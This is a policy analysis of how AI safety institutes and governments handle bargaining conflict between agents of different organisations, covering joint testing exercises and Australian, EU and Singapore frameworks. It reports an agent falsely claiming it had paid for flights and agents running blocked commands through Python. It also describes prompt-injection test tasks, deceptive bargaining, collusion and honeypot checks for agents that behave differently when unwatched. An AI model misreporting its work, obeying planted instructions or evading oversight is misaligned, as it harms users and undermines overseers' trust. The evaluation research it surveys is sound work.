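Security work involves verifying an agent's identity and checking whether it obeys its principal. A conflict evaluation measures what two agents that pass both checks do to each other.

Suppose a hospital's agent wants to buy patient monitors from a supplier's agent. The hospital would pay up to $52,000, and the supplier would accept as little as $48,000. Neither agent knows the other's limit, and each considers every figure from $40,000 to $60,000 equally likely. Each makes one sealed offer. If the hospital's bid is at least as high as the supplier's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

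If the hospital's agent bid the full $52,000, it would miss fewer sales but overpay in many of those it made. It does better to bid a little less, and the supplier's agent does better to ask for more than $48,000. In the standard equilibrium, the hospital bids about $49,700 and the supplier asks for about $50,300. The bid is less than $700 below the asking price, but they still miss a sale worth $4,000 to them jointly.

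In this equilibrium, the agents trade only if the hospital's limit is at least $5,000 above the supplier's, which is a quarter of the $20,000 range. Only (3/4)², or 9/16, of worthwhile sales meet this condition, so the agents miss the other 44%. Those are the least valuable sales, and missing them costs the two sides about 16% of what they could have gained. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case if either side can refuse to trade and nobody subsidises the deal.

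NIST's projects could provide proof of each agent's identity and authority to trade, a secure channel for offers, and protection against hijacking. With all of these in place, the hospital's agent would still bid $49,700 and the supplier's would still ask for $50,300. Both agents would pass a security test, but both principals would be worse off than they needed to be.

### How identity and commitments could help

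Identity systems may not prevent conflict by themselves, but several arrangements that do prevent it depend on them. If the hospital knows it will deal with the same supplier every month, either side can lose future business by demanding too much today. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, repeated encounters and records of past behaviour both made models more cooperative, but neither works if an agent can cheat and come back under a new name.

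Contracts helped even more in that study, but a contract between agents does little good if a principal can disown it. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent could prove it was authorized to take a particular action, and how to trace that action back to a person's approval. With good answers, the hospital and the supplier could rely on a deal their agents had made. The two organizations could also agree in advance to a price based on the supplier's audited costs, which would remove much of the uncertainty that ruined the sale.

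Proof of authority can also reveal too much. A certificate that the hospital's agent may spend up to $52,000 would show the supplier the most it could charge. It would be safer to prove only that the agent may accept the price being offered. The two sides could also give their certified limits to a neutral program that reveals only whether a deal is possible and at what price. But the hospital might certify a limit of $50,000 to get a better price, which would recreate the original problem at the certification stage.

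Reliable commitments can also make outcomes worse, as binding contracts did in GT-HarmBench's games of Chicken. Their effect depends on what agents can commit to and when, and standards for agents could influence both.

One of NIST's open questions, posed by Booth and colleagues, is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a single task. Short-lived identities are often safer, because a thief can't use a stolen one for long. But an agent with a new identity for every task can't build up a reputation unless each identity can be traced to the same principal. CAISI could measure the difference by having the same models negotiate under both systems and counting the deals they miss.

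## Joint tests of agents by the international network

According to the European Commission, the International Network published the results of its third joint testing exercise, the largest its members had run, in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents and included every member except the United States, although it used CAISI's version of one of the tests.

The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that earlier rounds had shown how much small changes in method can alter a result. The organisers therefore kept the models anonymous and treated the scores as secondary. They divided the work into two strands, one on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by UK AISI. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing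 methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader too.)

### Leaks and fraud

The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), describes how Singapore's staff tested two models as agents. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller, with weights anyone could download. Each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They could choose from 132 simulated tools. Most tasks came from public test sets, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones about fraud such as phishing and impersonation.

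| Situation | Example | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| The request is harmless, but the agent comes across planted instructions | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignore or reject the planted instructions |
| The request is harmless but vague or unexpectedly risky | Post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Leave the password out, or ask the user |

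Depending on the language, Model A behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks (46% on average) and Model B in 14% to 35% (23% on average). The best scores in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises used different models and topics, and the agent exercise ran each task only once per model and language.

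The scores also mix safety with competence. An agent that failed to carry out a harmless request didn't pass, and in English this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canadian staff found that planted instructions worked less well in Farsi, apparently because the models had trouble following them. They expected safety in Farsi to fall as the models got better at the language.

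A test of bargaining would face the same problem. If a buyer's agent can't use the ordering system, the sale falls through without any conflict between the two sides.

Two more models, C and D, read the record of each task and judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and people did the same. Model C disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the people, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

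### Cybersecurity

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The agents tried each puzzle ten times. With the plain prompt, Model E solved about 10% of Cybench and 68% of Intercode, while Model F solved about 8% and 57%.

The testers then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or taking away a tool made little difference overall. Agents that lost the tool for running system commands often ran the same commands from inside a Python program. A higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's score but hardly affected Model F's. (UK AISI's summary has the two models the wrong way round.)

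The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the amount of text they could process on each attempt was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the plain prompt. Model E rarely gave up, but in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench it repeated itself until it reached the token limit. If these two models were bargaining, a tester could easily record both behaviours as deadlock, even though one model had quit early and the other had reached its limit.

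Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as missing files or services, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at Intercode and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the real file was "encrypt.py". This mistake ruined four attempts out of ten.

### Whether anything in the exercise counts as a second agent

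None of the published tasks brought together two agents with different principals. The planted instructions represented an attacker, as in CAISI's hijacking tests, but the text was written in advance and didn't change with the agent's actions. The judges acted for no principal and had no stake in the result, and they came in after the agent had finished, too late to change the outcome.

A later test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes came closer. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve everyday jobs, such as scheduling a meeting or handling a refund. Another model played the user and answered the agent's questions. In most of the jobs this user was the agent's own principal, so the two models were on the same side.

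In the customer service jobs, by contrast, the agent worked for a company and the user was the company's customer. In one job, a customer whose laptop was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it wasn't allowed to give. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery query perfectly but broke at least one safety rule in every run. The third followed all the rules.

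This set-up has two models, two parties and partly opposed interests, but it isn't a conflict evaluation. The customer isn't scored, and the testers didn't measure what either side lost by failing to settle. Both measures would be easy to add. Suppose the customer would keep the late laptop for £40 in compensation, and the company would pay up to £90 to avoid a return. The testers could tell each model its own limit, let them negotiate, and count how often the laptop is returned.

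The Singapore–Korea test grew out of the July 2025 exercise, but only two members ran it. The wider network does not seem to have run another exercise since. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for one and found none, and UK AISI's list of posts shows no later exercise up to late October 2026.

Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes in charge of the three exercises always ran the models themselves. Kenya contributed tasks and tools in July 2025, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. A member that wanted the network to test bargaining between agents would therefore probably need one of the better-equipped institutes to take up the idea.

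### The network's statements in 2026

CAISI hosted network members and AI companies in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST. UK AISI's statement from the meeting, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, appeared in February 2026. It lists five open questions and eight points of agreement, including that tests need clear aims, that others should be able to repeat them, and that safeguards may work differently in different languages. Neither list mentions interaction between agents.

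Two of the open questions would matter a good deal in designing a conflict evaluation. One is how to test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. The other is whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. For conflict, that theory would have to cover which agents are likely to meet, what they would fight over and who would be harmed.

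Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide defines an AI agent but doesn't discuss how agents affect each other. This omission is unsurprising because the guide excludes tests of agents and tests of propensity, and a conflict evaluation is normally both. The omission is also weak evidence about what members care about, since the guide leaves out agents that hack, which several members test regularly.

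UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says later guides will pay "particular attention" to "agentic capabilities". Guidance on capabilities could cover how well an agent negotiates, but the announcement doesn't mention propensities, such as whether an agent tends to walk away from good deals.

Singapore AISI's companion paper on testing whole systems, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), mentions multiple agents only in passing, when it describes the range of products a tester might meet. It puts "networks of collaborating agents" at the complicated end of that range. These are teams like the ones in UK AISI's research agenda, with a shared job and presumably a shared principal.

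The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, is a review of evidence written by outside experts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and UK AISI coordinates it, as UK AISI noted when the interim edition came out in May 2024. When the report discusses a risk from interacting agents, it shows that the experts found research worth summarising and that governments have had a chance to read about it, but not that any institute has chosen to work on the risk, let alone to build a test for it.

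### Why agent tests are hard to compare

In the Singapore–Korea test, the two institutes agreed on the tasks, the scoring rules, the three models and the judge, but each built its own software, and their results differed widely. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore and 35% in Korea. On the six Korean tasks, the institutes' results differed on which model was the most accurate.

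Baek and colleagues chose to let the test set-ups differ, so they can't tell which differences affected the results. In Singapore, the simulated user took turns with the agent, whereas in Korea the agent had to call the user as it would a tool. The institutes also set different limits on run length, and Korea connected some of its agents to live services, while Singapore used simulated ones.

A second agent that adapts would make this worse. In the quarrel over computer time, both sides get nothing if both hold out. Suppose one institute's software makes a model hold out 60% of the time and another's makes it 70%. Against a fixed opponent that holds out two thirds of the time, the rate of deadlock is 40% at the first institute and 47% at the second. If the model plays a copy of itself, the rates are 36% and 49%. The same quirk in the software now does about twice as much damage, because it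 affects both players. (With two different models, the quirks might instead partly cancel out, which would be harder to notice.)

That calculation covers a single move, but in a real negotiation each message depends on the one before, so a slightly different opening offer can lead to a completely different conversation. The July 2025 exercise had a mild version of this problem because some of the public test sets used a language model to make up the tools' replies, so the same action could get different answers. Singapore's team wrote those tools by hand so that every agent would face the same conditions, but a bargaining partner whose replies were fixed in this way would no longer be able to bargain.

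The second model may also fail to stay in its role. Baek and colleagues found that the simulated user sometimes swapped roles with the agent. A simulated customer that starts acting like the company's helpful assistant will reach a deal very quickly, and it would be a mistake to count that as cooperation.

The network's guide allows testers to adjust prompts for each model when they want to see its best performance. When two agents negotiate a sale, a better prompt for the buyer also changes the seller's result, so a model could score badly only because testers put more work into its opponent's prompt. The guide also warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. Institutes would have to match those conditions for both agents.

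Testing models against each other also takes more runs. Singapore and Korea each made 360 runs, testing three models ten times on each of twelve tasks. If each model had to play both roles against every model, including itself, there would be nine pairings and 1,080 runs. With ten models, there would be 100 pairings.

Institutes could avoid much of this by agreeing on a few standard opponents. An openly released model would work, because every institute could keep the same copy and run it in the same way, and its developer couldn't withdraw or update it. It would still respond to the other agent's messages. But it would become outdated, and a model that cooperates well with an older opponent may not cooperate with a newer one.

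Scoring, on the other hand, could be easier than in July 2025. A simple program can read the record in any language and find whether two agents agreed on a price and what the price was. The program should check the transaction rather than the agents' account of it. In one of Korea's tasks, an agent said it had paid for flights when the screen still showed the payment form, and then added the flights to the user's calendar.

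## Agents of different organisations in Australian, Singaporean and EU documents

On 10 August 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute released its first publication, which is probably the most detailed official account of what can go wrong when one organisation's agents deal with another's. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. A commission, like a grant, is evidence of interest but not of testing by the institute's own staff.

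*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is written for companies, policymakers and researchers, and makes no policy recommendations. It describes automated systems that already compete directly, for example by setting prices or bidding for advertising space. Agents that negotiate, however, still deal mostly with people. Examples include Pactum's agents, which bargain with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's, which negotiate freight rates.

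That could change without anyone planning it. If a company builds a chatbot for human customers and those customers start sending their own agents, the company is in a multi-principal setting it never tested for.

### Three levels of shared governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They call the levels tiers:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can inspect them all, change their instructions and shut them down.
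- Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The rules may come from a contract between them or from the owner of a marketplace.
- In *open environments*, agents meet on the public internet, and no authority governs them all.

The analogy given for the federated tier is a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a common framework.

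An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are. Each successive tier adds risks to those of the tiers before it, and each organisation has less control over what happens.

The tiers don't correspond exactly to the number of principals. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, even a team within a company, so two departments with separately governed agents can be in the federated tier. Separate organisations can also share interests. In a 2025 trial, thirteen banks worked together to detect fraud, and they all wanted the fraudsters caught. The framework therefore also separates federated systems with cooperative interests from those with divergent ones, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent. Conflict is mainly a risk in the divergent group.

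### Who can act on each failure

The report traces how a condition of a system, called a risk factor, leads to a particular failure. One risk factor is "mixed-motive dynamics", in which agents all want a task to succeed but disagree about how to divide the gains. Reid and colleagues link it to deceptive bargaining, overuse of shared resources and collusion.

They then list controls for each failure and identify who could apply them. Under federated governance, an organisation can control its own agents, the agreement can bind all participants, and the shared infrastructure can enforce rules automatically. The table covers the failures most relevant to agents with different principals. A dash means the report lists no control of that kind.

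| Failure | The organisation using the agent | The agreement between organisations | The shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bargaining | Have a person approve large or irreversible deals | Set standards of conduct, name arbitrators and allow cancellations | Provide enforceable promises, reputation records and proof of claims |
| Overuse of a shared resource | – | Require usage limits or sustainability goals, and test agents together | Charge for use, set quotas and slow everyone down when the resource runs low |
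| Collusion | Restrict free-form messages and monitor what agents write and do | Make those controls compulsory and require members to share data | Look for prices or bids that move together |
| Purchases nobody authorised | Have a person review important actions | – | Define key terms, have both agents confirm the deal and allow a cooling-off period |
| Market instability | – | – | Delay transactions and pause trading automatically |

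In deceptive bargaining, an agent may lie about how badly it needs something, behave honestly for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest, or find and exploit a flaw in the other agent. These tactics are not conflict in themselves, because a successful lie may produce a deal that favours the liar. They can cause conflict later if agents learn to distrust each other and start rejecting honest offers.

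The overuse of shared resources, on the other hand, is conflict under another name. Suppose that several companies' agents draw water from one reservoir. Each does better by taking more, whatever the others do, and together they empty it. Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint is no answer, because a company that limits its own agents will lose out to companies that don't. That is why the table has no control for an individual organisation in that row. (Their other example is a team of agents that use up one company's daily allowance of a paid online service. In that case there is only one principal, and the company can simply set a limit for each agent.)

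Organisations whose agents collude usually profit at their customers' expense, so those best placed to stop the collusion have little reason to. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to make monitoring compulsory. One of the controls is a "honeypot" test, in which testers tell an agent that nobody is watching and check whether its behaviour changes.

With conflict, the principals have a stronger incentive to act but less power to do so alone. Both lose when their agents fail to reach a worthwhile deal, so both would like to fix the problem. But a company that makes only its own agent more accommodating may pay more for what it buys. This is a good reason to put the remedies in a shared agreement, as the framework does for overused resources.

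### A purchase that should not have happened

In one of the report's short scenarios, two organisations' agents negotiate. A company that wants to buy server hardware sends a procurement agent, authorised to spend up to $20,000, to an online marketplace where suppliers have their own agents.

Maintenance problems prolong the negotiation over several days. Partway through, somebody at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the corrected limit. The supplier may already be acting on the agreement, so the company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

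Reid and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could confirm its authority again just before committing to a deal, and the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period in which a person can cancel.

These safeguards are sensible, but the agents in the scenario made a deal they shouldn't have made. That is almost the opposite of conflict, in which agents fail to make a deal they should have made.

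If the two agents had insisted on incompatible prices and missed a worthwhile sale, every safeguard in the scenario would still have worked, and the log would have recorded no failure.

Some safeguards could even make that outcome more common. If each company has a person review its agent's deals, each reviewer wrongly rejects one good deal in ten, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, then 19% of good deals fail. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that human review slows a system down and makes it harder to expand, but they don't discuss the deals it might lose. For a purchase of servers, review is probably worth the lost deals, but a company that wants to measure this loss would have to count the deals that fail as well as the ones that go wrong.

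A cooling-off period gives a principal time to catch a mistake, but it similarly weakens the agent's promise, because the other side can't rely on the deal until the period ends. A supplier with limited stock might refuse to deal on those terms.

### How conflict lost its place on the list

Gradient's earlier report came closer to treating conflict as a failure in its own right. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, looked only at agents that a single organisation controls. They picked out six failures:

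- unreliable results that spread from one agent to the next;
- misunderstandings between agents;
- shared weaknesses among agents built on similar models;
- agents that conform to each other's mistakes;
- agents that misjudge what others know or want;
- "mixed motive dynamics", in which agents each pursue a rational goal and together reach a worse result.

The last of these is very close to Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict, even though the report is about a single organisation.

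The 2025 report left agents of different organisations for later work and predicted that they would bring "new strategic risks". It was meant to help organisations identify and analyse failures, not address them. The 2026 report fills both gaps, but it treats mixed motives as a risk factor, whereas the 2025 report listed them as a failure. It lists deception, overuse and collusion as the resulting failures, but not a simple failure to agree.

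The new report's glossary defines 36 failures, and none is called conflict. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web summary of the same title, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), does mention "conflict or collusion" as examples of harmful strategies that can emerge when agents represent different interests. The summary explains collusion but gives no example of conflict.

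The framework's main use is to show who can act on each failure and where nobody can, so a failure without an entry is assigned no controls and no responsible party. A company that worked carefully through the list could prepare for agents that lie, leak data or fix prices without ever checking how often its own agent rejects good offers.

### The tests that Australia's report proposes

Reid and colleagues recommend a good deal of testing, though they ran no tests themselves. They start from the premise that a set of safe agents doesn't necessarily make a safe system. A company can test its own agents together, but it can't test a supplier's agent without access to it.

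Reid and colleagues propose that organisations in a federated system should have to test their agents jointly. The organisations would share the results and infrastructure, including a realistic test environment. A company without such an arrangement could build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, or use copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues consider this weaker evidence because it depends on guesses about how the other agents work.

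They also call for "arenas" in which agents from many organisations interact over long periods. They argue that deceptive bargaining, tacit collusion and the overuse of resources across organisations arise only when the agents really have different goals, so one company can't reproduce these behaviours faithfully by itself. They cite ARIA's plans in Britain as part of this work.

Such an arena would meet every condition for a conflict evaluation except possibly the last, a measure of what the agents lose by failing to agree. Reid and colleagues want evidence of collective failures, but they don't propose counting failed deals or estimating the resulting losses, which would be a small addition to their very ambitious plan.

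The plan has practical difficulties, and the report acknowledges several of them. Testing many agents together takes many runs, and the results can go out of date. An agent that books restaurant tables might do well against a handful of rivals, then six months later face dozens that have adapted to its methods. Companies also may not want to show their trading partners how their agents bargain, especially if the partners can then train their own agents against them.

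Reid and colleagues think testers will have to rely more on capability (what an agent can do) and less on propensity (what it tends to do) as the conditions of use become more uncertain. If an agent might meet anybody, testers can't recreate the encounters that would show its propensity. Capability tests may be good enough for hacking, where knowing the worst an agent can do is useful in itself. They're less helpful for conflict, which depends mostly on propensity.

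### Suspicion on the open internet

The problem is worst in the open tier, where an agent may be unable to identify the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. An organisation can either limit its own agent to a narrow job with few tools, or give it more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, gives businesses similar advice on behalf of Australia's National AI Centre.

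Reid and colleagues cite two studies that support this caution. In one, models playing the deceivers in Werewolf won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. In the other, a single persuasive opponent lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points.

But Reid and colleagues observe that agents in the open tier can't easily distinguish a misunderstanding from an attack. A suspicious agent that treats both as attacks will break off some negotiations with honest agents when a question could have cleared up the misunderstanding. An agent with a narrow job may also have no authority to offer a compromise, such as later delivery in return for a lower price.

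Shared standards could reduce this burden, but nobody has the authority to make everyone adopt them. The report draws a comparison with secure websites, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. There is no equivalent for agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. An agent's reputation is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted if one person can create a hundred agents to vouch for each other.

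Another concern in the report is that better agents negotiate better deals. Their owners could spend the profits on computing power to improve the agents and increase their advantage. That would be unfair to people with weaker agents, but it isn't conflict, and a test that measured only failed deals would miss it.

### What the EU's code asks of developers

The Australian controls are mostly for organisations that use agents and for the platforms where agents meet. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is for companies that develop the underlying models. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The chapter covers models, not the systems people build with them, but developers that sign the code agree to consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software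 that others may build around a model.

An appendix lists features of a model that could cause a systemic risk. These include its capabilities, such as an ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its propensities. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias as examples of propensities. The appendix also appears to list collusion and "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI systems.

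If it does, the code treats conflict much as a conflict evaluation would, as something a model may tend towards. However, conflict depends on both sides, as the mixed pairings in GT-HarmBench showed. A developer can measure how its model behaves with particular partners, but the model's propensity to conflict may vary with the partner.

A place on that list creates a fairly light duty. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must always analyse and evaluate at least four risks:

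- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and must take their model's propensities into account when deciding which of these risks it poses. If a developer concludes that conflict with other AI systems could lead to a systemic risk, it must analyse that risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if necessary. It need not take these steps for conflict if it reasonably concludes otherwise.

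The wording of the code initially leaves developers to judge whether such failures between agents need investigating. If two companies' shopping agents often fail to agree on a price, the waste could add up to a lot of money, but it would be hard to call it a threat to public health or safety. A developer has a much stronger reason to investigate if it expects its model to negotiate emergency supplies between electricity companies, where a deadlock could leave a city without power.

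Signatories also have to report serious incidents. According to BCLP, they have two days to do so when a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The authorities might therefore learn of the blackout through an incident report even if the developer had never assessed conflict as a risk. However, they would learn of it only after it had happened, and they would not hear about negotiations that had nearly failed.

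Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, but the code is voluntary and they may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If they rely on the code, the European Commission's AI Office can use it to assess their compliance, according to another page on the site. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026. It includes requests for information, access to models and, in extreme cases, recalls.

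The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory how it had considered conflict between AI systems. It isn't clear whether the Office has asked any of them. A good answer might be a set of test results or a paragraph explaining why the signatory thought the risk too small to pursue.

### Singapore's example of conflict

Singapore's guidance is more explicit about conflict between agents than any of the other documents. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, not from the country's AI safety institute. The minister Josephine Teo launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

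IMDA updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version, 1.5, adds a passage on the risks of interacting agents. Under "collaborative failures", IMDA lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the same three categories that Hammond and colleagues use. It refers readers to Gradient's 2025 report for an account of these risks.

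IMDA's example of conflict takes place inside one company. A customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. This conflict is wasteful in some cases. For example, the limit might be $50 and the customer willing to accept that amount. If the support agent keeps offering $80 and the revenue protection agent keeps blocking it, the complaint drags on and the company may lose the customer, even though a $50 refund would have met both agents' targets.

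The company can easily fix this by telling the support agent about the limit. That would be much harder if the agents worked for different companies, since neither company would want to reveal its limit. In IMDA's example of collusion, pricing agents from separate organisations watch each other and settle on higher prices. The framework uses the word "conflict" elsewhere, but not for agents of different organisations.

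IMDA advises companies to test agents individually and together to find effects that appear only in groups, "such as competitive behaviours". It recommends realistic test environments and repeated runs, because an agent may behave differently each time. It warns that outcomes become harder to predict when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't inspect the other organisation's system. It doesn't propose a way to measure conflict or a limit on how much is acceptable.

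The specific controls that IMDA suggests for interacting agents would do more about the other risks than about conflict. IMDA recommends that agents exchange messages in fixed formats and share less memory. Fixed formats prevent some misunderstandings and make it harder to insert malicious instructions, but they don't stop an agent from demanding too much money.

One of the framework's company case studies also describes a test of a multi-step agent system at the property company City Developments Limited. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in as users with different permissions and tried to get information those users weren't entitled to, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. The test used seven accounts and covered four areas of the business. It checked for data leaks, and the agent only had to refuse, so there was no bargaining to measure.

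Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that companies don't have to follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do. They therefore have reason to worry about an agent that leaks data or breaks a contract, but an agent that only turns down a good deal is less likely to get them sued.

### Naming, asking and measuring

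The table sorts the documents by how far each goes towards a conflict evaluation.

| Document | Does it name conflict? | Does it ask for a measurement? | Does it report one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient's 2025 report | As "mixed motive dynamics" | It suggests ways to analyse the failure | No, it is a guide to methods |
| Australia's 2026 report | Not as a separate failure, though the department's summary uses the word | It recommends joint tests but no count of failed deals | No test of its own |
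| EU code of practice | Apparently, as a propensity of models | Only if a developer thinks it could lead to a systemic risk | No |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, with an example inside one company | It recommends testing agents together | No test of conflict |

The Australian report cites the closest thing to a result, simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of models shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. Given neutral instructions, the models usually used up the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it.

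## Evidence that conflict-focused groups influenced the institutes

Singapore's framework divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and the EU's code apparently names all three too. The Cooperative AI Foundation published this division in a February 2025 report, and had shown the EU's drafters a shortened draft of it in 2024. Officials may therefore have got the idea from the foundation. But people working on the same problem often arrive at similar categories, and writing down a category is much easier than running a test.

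### Two groups with the same main funder

Two organisations have done the most to draw attention to conflict between AI systems. The older is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, which aims to reduce "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. One of its main concerns is catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers started it in July 2013, and it belonged to a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

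In 2020 Jesse Clifton, who later ran the centre, wrote a research agenda for it called *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton borrowed from political scientists' explanations of why two countries that would both gain from a settlement may still fight, such as that each hides its strength or that neither trusts the other to keep its word. Clifton wanted to know when the same would happen to AI systems.

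The Cooperative AI Foundation came out of mainstream AI research. In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wanted researchers to build systems that can understand others, communicate, make commitments and work within institutions. The foundation followed in May 2021, with an announcement in *Nature* and $15 million from a Swiss non-profit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. That funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

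"Cooperative AI" covers much more than preventing conflict. It includes AI systems that help people reach agreements, and the foundation also wants to prevent harmful cooperation between AI systems. A government that uses the term may have no interest in conflict.

Macroscopic Ventures funds both the Cooperative AI Foundation and CLR. In 2024 it gave the foundation $3.0 million, nearly all of the foundation's income that year (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, 2024). The groups also share people. The foundation listed Clifton under both organisations for a seminar in March 2022. Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025, joined the foundation's board that June, and now makes grants for Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation has also given CLR £74,344 to study how AI agents come to have goals such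 as spite. If both groups give an official the same advice, it therefore shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

### How each group hopes to have an effect

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) adopted a strategy to overcome the "limited attention" that universities, AI companies and governments give to its field. For policy, the strategy was to join consultations, bring its researchers into them, and persuade other funders to support the work. By December 2025, the foundation was hosting a reception at the House of Lords and joining private discussions among policymakers about dangerous uses of AI (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025*, 2025). The reception is decent evidence that the foundation has influential contacts, but not that it changed their views.

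The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has concentrated on AI companies. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that staff are drafting policies that companies could use to make advanced AI systems more likely to use "safe Pareto improvements", which are agreements that make a failed negotiation less destructive without changing the bargaining itself.

In the quarrel over computer time, both companies get nothing if both agents hold out. They could agree in advance that the machine will then run some of each company's less urgent jobs, so that each gets 1 point. If each agent still holds out two thirds of the time, the expected total rises from 3.33 points to 4.22. But the agreement also makes holding out more tempting, because an agent that holds out would now do at least as well as one that yields, whatever the other does. If both always held out, the total would fall to 2, below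 the original 3.33. The agents therefore have to bargain as if they would still get nothing if both held out. CLR's staff have been studying when agents would fail to use such agreements and when efforts to promote them might backfire.

This is probably either group's most original idea about conflict, but CLR's review doesn't mention presenting it to governments. The foundation is a much more likely source of any direct influence on the institutes.

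### What would count as influence

The table lists seven signs of influence, ordered from least to most commitment by the institute. They needn't occur in this order. The last column gives a best guess at what would have happened if the groups had never existed.

| Sign | Evidence so far | Without the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Documented for UK AISI and Singapore, apparently for the EU code | Officials would still have worried about collusion, but perhaps not used the same three categories |
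| Citation | Documented for UK AISI | Staff would have cited other work on agents |
| Advice or submissions | Documented for the EU code; no known submission to CAISI | The EU code might not have named conflict |
| Staff moves | One documented, from UK AISI to the foundation | No difference to anything published before October 2026 |
| Joint funding | Documented with ARIA, but with no safety institute | ARIA would still have funded research on agents |
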